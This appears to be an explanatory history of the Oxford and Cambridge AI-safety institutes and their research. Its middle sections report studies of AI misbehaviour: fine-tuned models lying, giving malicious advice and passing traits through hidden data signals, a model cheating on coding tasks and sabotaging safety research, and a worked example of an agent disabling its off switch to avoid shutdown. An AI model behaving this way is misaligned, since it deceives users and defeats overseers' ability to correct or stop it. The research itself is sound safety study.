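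Imitation still seems to be part of the explanation. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't score points by being vague. The same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a model family the researchers hadn't used to select questions. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Knowledge of the world had improved with size, including knowledge of what people wrongly believe about it.

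### What became of the trend

Lin and colleagues expected better prompts and further training to help more than size alone. In a later version of their paper, they reported that some newer models were again improving with size, but very slowly. On a straight-line projection, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice test even with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3. The researchers warned that progress would probably be faster than this projection, which proved correct. In January 2025, they reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, was probably close to human level on a new two-choice version of the test.

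By then even models without post-training seemed to become more truthful with size. They still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training helped a lot. So the original advice, to train models for truthfulness instead of relying on scale, held up better than the trend it was based on.

The researchers made the two-choice version because a model could do well on the old multiple-choice test by picking the odd one out. This worked because several of the wrong answers to a question were often paraphrases of one another. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, built a program that answered about two thirds of a sample correctly without seeing the questions.

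The replacement has a similar problem. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Without seeing any question, a simple classifier that used six features of the wording, including length and hedging, identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers removed 314 of the 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, but the ranking of 14 open models stayed nearly the same. These results give more reason to distrust the absolute scores than the rankings.

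A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model is truthful. The questions have been public since 2021, the best models score close to the maximum, and the test never covered long answers or conversations with someone trying to mislead the model. A sudden drop in a model's score can still show that further training has damaged the model.

### Truthfulness and honesty

In October 2021, a month after the benchmark, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards that society could apply to what AI systems say. Owen Cotton-Barratt led an FHI programme that gave young researchers two years to explore the institute's subjects. The paper's eight authors also included a philosopher from the Global Priorities Institute and an OpenAI researcher.

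Their proposal depends on a distinction between two properties:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true.
- A system is honest if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S.

Evans and colleagues preferred to regulate truthfulness rather than honesty. Someone who sincerely gives a tourist the wrong directions is honest but not truthful. They preferred truthfulness because an inspector can compare a statement with the evidence, whereas it may be unclear what a language model believes or whether it has beliefs at all. A rule that required only honesty could also backfire. For example, a company might train a sales assistant to be honest and also reward it for sales. If customers buy more when they hear that a faulty heater is safe, the assistant can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that the heater is safe.

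It is also hard to say whether a system with many parts is honest. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false, and most people would say the company had lied. Under a truthfulness standard, a company could be responsible for a false statement whichever part of its system produced it.

No system can be right every time, so the working standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. An assistant would be negligent if it recommended a drug after overlooking a published safety warning it had access to, but not if it relied on good evidence that a later trial overturned. The standard would rise as AI improved, and it would not require proof of an intention to deceive.

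A standard that only prohibits false statements leaves some gaps. A system can meet it by staying silent, just as a model can score 100% for truth on TruthfulQA by refusing to answer. The system can also mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. "Truthful AI" suggests that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a neutral third party would find the previous answer misleading. This works only if the system answers the follow-up truthfully.

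Someone would also have to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* proposes bodies to certify systems before release and others to rule on disputed statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. Having several bodies gives some protection but raises the chance that at least one is captured, so they considered decentralised systems modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this reasoning seems to assume that such bodies stay independent unless something goes wrong. The objection is much more serious for questions about elections and wars, where governments have the strongest reasons to control the answer, than for questions about broken mirrors.

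### Putting a number on confidence

A model that must sometimes guess can still be useful if its output shows which answers are guesses. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with a level of confidence, such as "61%" or "medium". The aim was calibration, meaning that about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence should be correct. A language model already assigns probabilities to words, but these are a poor guide to its confidence in a claim. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the claim is almost certain.

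The researchers collected about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with GPT-3's answers. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type. For example, if GPT-3 solved 30% of the subtractions with numbers of a certain length, they labelled all its answers to those problems "30%", including the correct ones. They then trained GPT-3 on these labels and tested its stated confidence on unfamiliar problems.

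They scored each confidence p by (p − c)², where c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained model averaged 0.220, while the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own answers averaged 0.374. On multiplication and division, the trained model did worse than those probabilities, averaging 0.155 to their 0.104. A single fixed confidence, chosen from the training problems, scored 0.153 on multiplication and division, about the same as the trained model.

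GPT-3's calibration carried over only in part. The model was underconfident on the questions with several answers, probably because they were much easier for it than the training problems. Its median accuracy across tasks was 65% on that set, against 21% in training. The training labels also reflected only how hard each type of problem was, not which answers within a type were doubtful. Lin and colleagues showed that simple cues such as the size of the numbers couldn't explain the results, and they found evidence that GPT-3 was drawing on what it had learned in pretraining about its own likely errors. They believed this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated confidence in ordinary language.

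### Evans's work after Oxford

Evans now runs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley with the same name as the 2021 proposal. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he has mentored more than 30 junior researchers. On his own site, Evans lists himself as an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which links one of FHI's lines of research to the Berkeley centre.

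His later papers are less about whether a model's answers are true and more about what it learns from training, including about itself. His 2025 conference papers listed on dblp include one on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Robert Long, who had led the digital minds programme at FHI, is a co-author.

The best known is *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley, Evans and six others presented the same year. They took GPT-4o, already a helpful assistant, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards the model lied and gave malicious advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis.

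Evans described the controls in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. When the group trained GPT-4o on the same requests with secure code, the misalignment did not appear. It was also mostly absent when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to study it in a computer security class. Training on code, even insecure code, is therefore not enough to explain the result. The misalignment seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who trusts it. Other people had not expected this result when the group described the experiment and asked them to predict the outcome.

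A later replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), measured the change in GPT-4o on six tests. Misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on a general test of alignment. TruthfulQA still detected the increase, although it had become nearly useless for comparing the best models.

The effect varies widely between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original study it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Others found no effect from insecure code in a newer Qwen model. Evans suspects that weaker models don't understand the code well enough to see why hiding the flaw is wrong. The 2026 replication also found that models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more.

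*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result with insecure code, then trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several other fields, which caused more misalignment than the code had. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. This is worrying because people who check training data are more likely to miss subtle errors.

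Evans tentatively attributes the result to the character that post-training gives a model. The model could fit the insecure code by learning to play an assistant that is kind and honest except when writing Python. That character almost never appears in human writing, while generally malicious characters are familiar, so training may produce a malicious one more easily. This explanation is consistent with Russell's worry that models pick up human aims from text, but it concerns which character a model plays and doesn't establish whether the model has aims of its own.

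The obvious remedies can hide the problem. Evans's group trained a model mostly on ordinary recipes, with a few seafood recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. When they asked it how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when they asked about doing so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A safety test that didn't mention the sea would have missed this behavior.

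Checking the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, Evans's group made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. In another experiment, a model instructed to like owls passed on that preference through numbers alone. Transmission works mainly when both models start from the same original model, so the signal probably lies in quirks of that network rather than in anything a human reader could find.

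The insecure-code experiment was artificial, but Anthropic later got a similar result under conditions closer to its normal training. A Claude model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also developed unrelated bad behaviour and tried to sabotage safety research when the company used it on a real project.

### Drexler's AI services

The discovery that narrow training can change a model's whole character also bears on an older idea from FHI, which Eric Drexler presented in *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2. Drexler, who worked in the office next to Nick Bostrom's, disagreed with the picture of superintelligence as a single agent with a goal. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited task.

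On this view, a collection of AI services can be generally intelligent as a whole. One service might translate, another write software and a third check the results. If the collection can also develop a new service whenever someone needs one, it can do anything a general agent could. It can also speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself, because some services can design and test others while people decide which ones to use.

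Drexler used FHI's own orthogonality thesis to argue that a highly intelligent system need not seek money or influence. The thesis allows such a system to have a very limited goal, such as translating a document by noon with a fixed amount of computing power. Money or influence that arrived next year wouldn't help it reach that goal, so instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it. Drexler also proposed having some systems suggest plans and others look for flaws, with no shared memory that would help them collude. He didn't think this made AI safe, since people could use the AI services to do harm or to build dangerous agents.

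In 2023 Drexler compared the report with later developments and thought its general model still fitted well, although language models were unlike anything he had foreseen. Pretraining had confirmed that a system can learn a great deal without pursuing goals in the world. He had also predicted that AI could use large collections of text to learn what people approve of, and language models had done so.

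He had been wrong to expect a separate, specialised system for each service. One language model can translate, write code and give advice, depending on its instructions. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated. He also accepted that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. Even if a language model has no lasting goal of its own, it can play the part of an agent that has one.

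Drexler regarded additional training as a way to focus a general model on one task and make it more reliable. *Emergent Misalignment*, published two years later, reports that additional training on only Python code changed GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about history and money. Even if developers use a service built from a general model for only one task, they can't assume that the additional training affected only that task.

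Drexler knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a set of services. His critics, who focused on demand, replied that someone who wants to get rich would happily pay for an agent that can earn money with almost no supervision. They added that armies and companies might fear that services requiring human approval at each step would react too slowly against a rival's agent. One defender of Drexler answered that officers would rather have a swarm of cheap drones than the smartest possible robot dog.

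The critics were right that people would want such agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, and told them to help any researcher who asked. Over two weeks, twenty researchers made ordinary requests or tried to make the agents misbehave. The study recorded ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour.

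These agents had the open-ended role and lasting memory that Drexler considered unnecessary. They were still far from the superintelligent agent he argued against, and the study can't show that a set of narrower services would have been less useful. His forecast has held up less well than his design advice. Following that advice would mean denying an email assistant access to the command line and clearing its memory after each task, which would make it less convenient.

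## How the Oxford institutes closed and where their work went

FHI was shrinking while Evans and Drexler were publishing their work on AI. By June 2022 it employed no more people than in 2017, even though it had more money than it could spend.

### How a hiring freeze shrinks an institute

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and could hire staff or accept grants only through the faculty's administrators. This was slow even in good years. According to Sandberg, staff once had to read and write 308 emails before spending any of a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant from 2018 remained unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to handle hiring, most of which it later stopped.

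*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter from a journalist's book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, is the fullest account by an outsider of the faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising. It dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that the faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiation.

A hiring freeze shrinks a group without dismissals, because nobody replaces the people who leave. This happens quickly if most of the group have short contracts. FHI offered contracts of two or three years because it is almost impossible to dismiss people at Oxford and the institute wanted to take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of new staff when their first contract ended.

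If all 40 people at FHI before the pandemic were on two-and-a-half-year contracts with staggered end dates, 16 contracts would end in the first year. About five of those people would stay on and 11 would leave. The institute would normally hire 11 replacements. The table shows how staff numbers would fall without them, and how much slower the decline would be if more contracts were renewed or the posts were permanent.

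| Years without hiring | 2.5-year contracts, 30% renewed | 2.5-year contracts, 70% renewed | Permanent posts, 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 29 | 35 | 38 |
| 2 | 21 | 31 | 36 |
| 3 | 15 | 27 | 34 |

Several of FHI's senior researchers stayed for more than a decade, so expiring contracts alone would have reduced its staff more slowly than these figures suggest. But it also lost its largest team all at once when the governance researchers left in 2021.

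Each departure made the next more likely, because the researchers who remained had fewer colleagues to work with and less help with paperwork. The Research Scholars Programme couldn't replace the young researchers who finished their two years, and its leader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022, and the faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

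FHI's senior staff considered having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics, a move they suspected the philosophers of blocking. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, heard about the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

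### Accounts of the cause

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the philosophers expected to hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them with another specialist in the subject 40 years later, whereas he wanted to hire quickly and change subjects when the world changed. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine version of the story, also reports that Bostrom regretted not closing FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

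The delays had consequences outside the university. Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it worldwide. This required software engineers from outside Oxford, and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept.

Sandberg also describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he partly blames FHI. He thinks it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure that it had outgrown. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but believed it set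 the institute back administratively by about a year.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before moving to Cambridge, has written that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" while he was there. Most of the offences Ough lists were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charge.

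The two sides also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had grown larger than the faculty, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. In an online discussion titled *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one participant passed on gossip that the university particularly disliked the hiring of many junior people for the governance and scholars programmes. This is hearsay, but both programmes did start in the three years before the freeze.

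Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. In its reply to Ough, the university mentioned only that it regularly reviews how it organises research. According to Bostrom, officials told him that Oxford lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. The philosopher who chaired the faculty from 2018 declined to comment. Nearly all the detailed evidence therefore comes from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty's administrators might describe the same years differently.

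Critics of the institute point to its reputation and its ideas. The philosopher Émile Torres called its work "eugenics on steroids" and objected to longtermism in particular. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996, when he was 23. Bostrom published it with an apology in January 2023, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. A few months before the email appeared, Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses had collapsed in a huge fraud. He was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and had close ties to FHI.

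Both scandals broke about two years after the freeze began, so they can't have caused it, but they may have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. Ough reports that Oxford hasn't contradicted this.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same faculty as FHI and shared its building and a major funder, outlasted it by 15 months. GPI employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and would have been an obvious target if the faculty had mainly objected to longtermism. But its papers looked much more like ordinary academic philosophy and economics than FHI's did. Administrative friction and FHI's unusual style of research are therefore a better explanation for its closure than ideology, although the comparison doesn't show who was more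 at fault.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was poor and perhaps harmful. In her view, the institute treated risks from AI, disease and climate change as separate problems when it should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. She also thought Bostrom was too stubborn to run an institute in a difficult political setting, a criticism that is close to Cotton-Barratt's and bears directly on the closure. Nothing in Oxford's statements indicates that the quality of the research was a reason for closing the institute.

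### Whether language models played a part

None of these people cites a disagreement over language models as a cause. Few of FHI's researchers worked on such models, and the recorded disputes were about hiring, grants and university rules. The freeze began in the year GPT-3 appeared, but when staff listed threats to the institute's survival in 2019, many had already suggested administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze.

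Some outsiders thought that AI had developed differently from what FHI expected. Seth Baum, who works at another research organisation on catastrophic risk, told Ough that Bostrom's picture of a single system taking over the world looked outdated, because AI seemed to be heading towards many systems. Baum thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake and said the technology might yet move towards a single system. He did not offer this as an explanation for Oxford's decision to close FHI. Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that his thinking had not fundamentally changed.

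Language models may have had an indirect effect. As AI companies grew, FHI's researchers had more and better-paid alternatives to a short contract at Oxford. The freeze also prevented the institute from recruiting people with experience of training large models, so it couldn't have pivoted fully to language models even if its leaders had wanted to. The faculty was still interested in AI and became the home of a new AI laboratory, which Oxford announced within four months of closing FHI.

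### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The governance team had avoided most of this by leaving earlier. Sandberg writes that it left to get away from the faculty's restrictions. The team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), said at the time that it left because Oxford wouldn't let its director, Allan Dafoe, combine his post with a possible senior job at DeepMind. The two explanations are compatible, since refusing a joint appointment was itself a restriction. GovAI relaunched on 28 October 2021 as a non-profit that could hire and raise money for itself. It stayed in the same building as FHI, and Ben Garfinkel, who also worked at FHI, became acting director.

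Before ChatGPT, the team mostly studied AI as a powerful future technology. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities that corrected several common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits with humanity. The promise should cost companies little to make while such profits are unlikely, and should be hard to abandon later. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons in the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control.

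None of this research depended on how the AI would work. A windfall clause would be the same whether the profits came from a language model or a robot. This made the research less vulnerable than technical alignment work to a change in technology, but also less useful to an official deciding what a company should do before releasing a particular model.

After ChatGPT's release, GovAI's researchers wrote for government officials. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues at many other organisations described three difficulties with the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and the abilities can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals the model. The paper proposed that governments set safety standards, create ways to enforce them, and require developers to register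 and report. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which Anderljung wrote with Hilary Greaves of GPI and others, considers what to do if restrictions on developers fail. Many dangerous AI abilities become cheaper to reproduce each year, so a rule that covers a few large companies will eventually miss most of the people who could misuse those abilities. The paper recommends that societies also prepare for harm. For example, banks could respond to AI-written fraud by making fraudulent transfers harder, detecting them sooner or compensating victims.

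GovAI continued this shift in its report on 2024, announcing more work for American policymakers and new research teams on threat assessment and risk management. In June 2025 it opened an office in London and moved there from Oxford.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the centre was founded on the premise, speculative at the time, that AI would probably transform the world within decades. By the start of 2026 the centre thought the transformation was under way and the main question was what decision-makers could do about it. GovAI helps them by publishing analysis and by training people for jobs that governments and other institutions struggle to fill. It describes 2025 as its most productive year for research and expects demand to keep growing. An organisation's own annual report is weak evidence of its influence, but the centre has clearly grown since FHI closed. It has kept its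 original subject and applied it to language models, so it is an example of extension as well as dispersal.

### The Global Priorities Institute's work on AI

GPI came to AI much later. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt set out five priorities: decisions under uncertainty, more empirical research, a wider network of economists, new fields and topics, and support for young researchers. She mentioned AI only under new fields and topics, where the institute was looking into whether it had anything useful to contribute.

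The institute's researchers mostly applied methods they already had. Charles Jones, an economist affiliated with the institute, treated advanced AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) as a gamble that could make people much richer or kill everyone. How much risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

In a simplified version of Jones's model, life at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units, and AI would either multiply consumption by ten or, with probability p, cause extinction. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the richer life is worth 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 8.3 is more than 6, so the risk can be as high as about 28%. If extra money loses its value faster, so that life is worth 7 − 1/c at c times today's consumption, the richer life is worth only 6.9 and the acceptable risk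 falls to 13%. Under this second assumption even infinite wealth would be worth only 7, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above one in seven. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, because the possible gain, like the possible loss, would then include years of life.

Philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) disagreed about how dangerous AI is. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputed the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate, and in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he criticised attempts to prove that capable agents will seek power. Adam Bales and two colleagues, by contrast, surveyed the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Such papers examined ideas that FHI had made famous, but rarely depended on the details of language models.

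In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which FHI counts among its key papers, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked whether existing AI systems, including language models, had them. They concluded that no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with many of these properties. Butlin also worked at GPI, where this line of research continued after FHI closed.

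### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

GPI's most technical work on AI safety was Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown. In the off-switch game, a machine no longer has a reason to defer to the human once it is certain what the human wants. Thornley wanted agents that wouldn't interfere with the switch even when they were certain.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). He calls everything an agent does and brings about before shutdown a trajectory, and its length is how long the agent runs. Suppose an agent runs a shop. If the agent is going to shut down this Sunday, it would rather earn £200 by then than £100. But it has no preference between earning either sum by this Sunday and earning any sum by a shutdown the following Sunday.

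Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between £100 with a shutdown this Sunday and £100 with a shutdown next Sunday, and it prefers £110 to £100 when the shutdown is next Sunday, it must also prefer £110 with the later shutdown to £100 with the earlier one. An extra £10 is enough to make it delay its shutdown. An agent with POST can also prefer £110 to £100 when the shutdown is next Sunday, but have no preference between either of those options and £100 with a shutdown this Sunday. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

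An agent rarely knows exactly when it will shut down, so it also needs a way to choose when there are only probabilities. An ordinary agent values an action a by its expected utility, which adds up the results for each possible length l:

V(a) = Σ P(l | a) · U(a, l)

Here P(l | a) is the probability that the action leads to that length, and U(a, l) is the average utility if it does. The agent can raise the total by making long, productive runs more likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. The agent still maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. We can write this by replacing P(l | a) with a weight w(l) that is the same for every action:

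V(a) = Σ w(l) · U(a, l)

Suppose the shop agent can spend its first hour disabling the off switch. It loses an hour's work, so it does slightly worse whether it stops early or late. In this example, the neutral agent gives equal weight to stopping early and stopping late.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Ordinary agent's value | Neutral agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
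| Work normally | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Disable the switch first | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 6 |

The ordinary agent disables the switch because this makes the long run much more likely. The neutral agent doesn't value that change in likelihood, so disabling the switch would only waste an hour. It would leave the switch alone whatever weights it gave the two lengths, because working normally is better at both. The argument relies on resistance having some drawback, because otherwise the two actions would tie and the agent would have no reason to choose one over the other.

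The same neutrality could make an agent careless. A delivery robot might save a minute by crossing a railway line. If its designers count destruction by a train as a shutdown, the robot will ignore that danger when it chooses its route. They would need to give it another reason to avoid the crossing, such as the value of the parcels or the safety of the passengers. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful, but he addresses only resistance to shutdown, and an agent with POST could still do a great deal of damage before anyone turned it off.

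His proof, like the theorems about assistance games, applies only to agents that meet its conditions. Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tested a way of training such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). Simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to extend the game. An ordinary reward would teach them to press it whenever the longer game had more coins.

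The researchers changed this reward in two ways. They divided the value of the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, so a perfect short game earned as much as a perfect long one. They also reduced the reward each time the agent chose a length it had already chosen in the same series of games. If each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that has played two long games in a series earns 19% less for a third than for its first short game. The best strategy is to choose the length at random and collect coins efficiently at both lengths, and the agents learned to do this.

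These agents were not language models, so the experiment is only early evidence about the systems people now use. Language models are trained on many stories about people, and fictional machines, that fight to stay alive. Training one on short games might make it neutral in those games without changing its behavior in a month-long project. For a convincing test, researchers would need to train a language model on one set of tasks and then give it quite different ones, in which it could delay its shutdown by making a small sacrifice. They would need to measure how often it did so and whether it still worked well.

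### What remains in Oxford

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. The institute gave no reason on its farewell page, where it said it hoped interested researchers would continue its work. It may have closed because of a lack of money, the departure of key staff or a decision by the university. GPI and FHI belonged to the same faculty, but that isn't enough to show that they closed for the same reason.

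MacAskill now works at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no formal connection with the university. Ough writes that Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse from FHI had joined him there by 2025. Forethought continues some of the old institutes' research but is not subject to the university's hiring rules.

Ord had also worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder. The school houses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose co-director, Robert Trager, also leads GovAI's work on international governance. The team that left Oxford therefore still has a link to the university. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, thanks Trager for advice on the agency's discussions of AI governance.

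Other former FHI members have scattered more widely. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler continues to work on AI strategy. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

Some of the most consequential departures came long before the freeze. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI and then helped develop RLHF. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. People with ties to FHI who worked elsewhere therefore influenced language models far more than the institute's own few researchers on the subject did.

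Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy now houses the Human-Centered AI Lab, which was announced in 2024. The university promised a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, which sounds a lot like FHI. But Ough noticed that the staff were entirely new and that the plans showed much more respect for classical philosophy than FHI did.

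## Model evaluation and risk policy at the Cambridge centres

The two Cambridge centres have outlasted both Oxford institutes, and since 2023 they have belonged to the same university institute. Language models changed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence much more than the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Leverhulme researchers who had built tests for animal-like machines began to test language models, while CSER added policy work on advanced AI to its older work on other dangers.

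### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

A crow can't explain how it solved a puzzle, so a psychologist has to infer what it understands from what it does. One success is poor evidence, because the crow may have understood the puzzle or may have learned by trial and error that pulling a certain string brings food. To find out which, the psychologist changes the puzzle so that the learned trick no longer works.

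*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) brought this approach to AI with software that lets researchers build new tests in a simulated arena. If a piece of food rolls behind a wall and the agent doesn't follow it, the agent may not represent things it can't see, or it may just be bad at steering round walls. A second test, in which the food stays visible behind glass, separates the two explanations.

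The centre's 2019 competition used ten categories of such tests, which entrants couldn't see in advance. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a paper on a later environment inspired by the competition's, the best entries did much worse than a human child in seven of the ten. The exceptions were fetching food, judging quantities and using an internal model of the surroundings.

This work continued after language models had taken over the field. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and Cheke, 2023), which came out a year after ChatGPT's release, presented a new version of the environment with 900 tasks and reported results for Dreamer-v3, then a leading reinforcement-learning agent. The centre's researchers held course with this work, but they also extended it by applying one idea from the animal tests to language models.

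The idea is that a score is different from an ability. A pupil who gets 80% on an easy arithmetic paper and 30% on a hard one the next day hasn't become worse at arithmetic. Her score depends on the paper as well as on her, so someone predicting her result on a third paper would need to know her ability. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from Valencia who helped design the 2019 arena, co-wrote both of the language-model studies below. His website lists him as the Leverhulme centre's Director of Research.

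### Fewer missing answers and more wrong ones

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) counts language models' wrong answers separately from their failures to answer. Most tests treat the two as the same, although a user who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. The paper is only partly the Leverhulme centre's work, because most of its six authors worked in Valencia.

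They tested 32 models from three families, GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM. The oldest were the original GPT-3 models of 2020, and the newest, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, came out in 2023. Some had only been pretrained, while others had also had post-training to make them follow instructions. The questions came from five areas:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits;
- unscrambling anagrams;
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another;
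- answering science questions, from school to graduate level;
- transforming information, for example shortening the talks in a conference timetable.

The researchers asked every question in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, and used the replies to give each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" was rated 18, and a graduate chemistry question almost 100.

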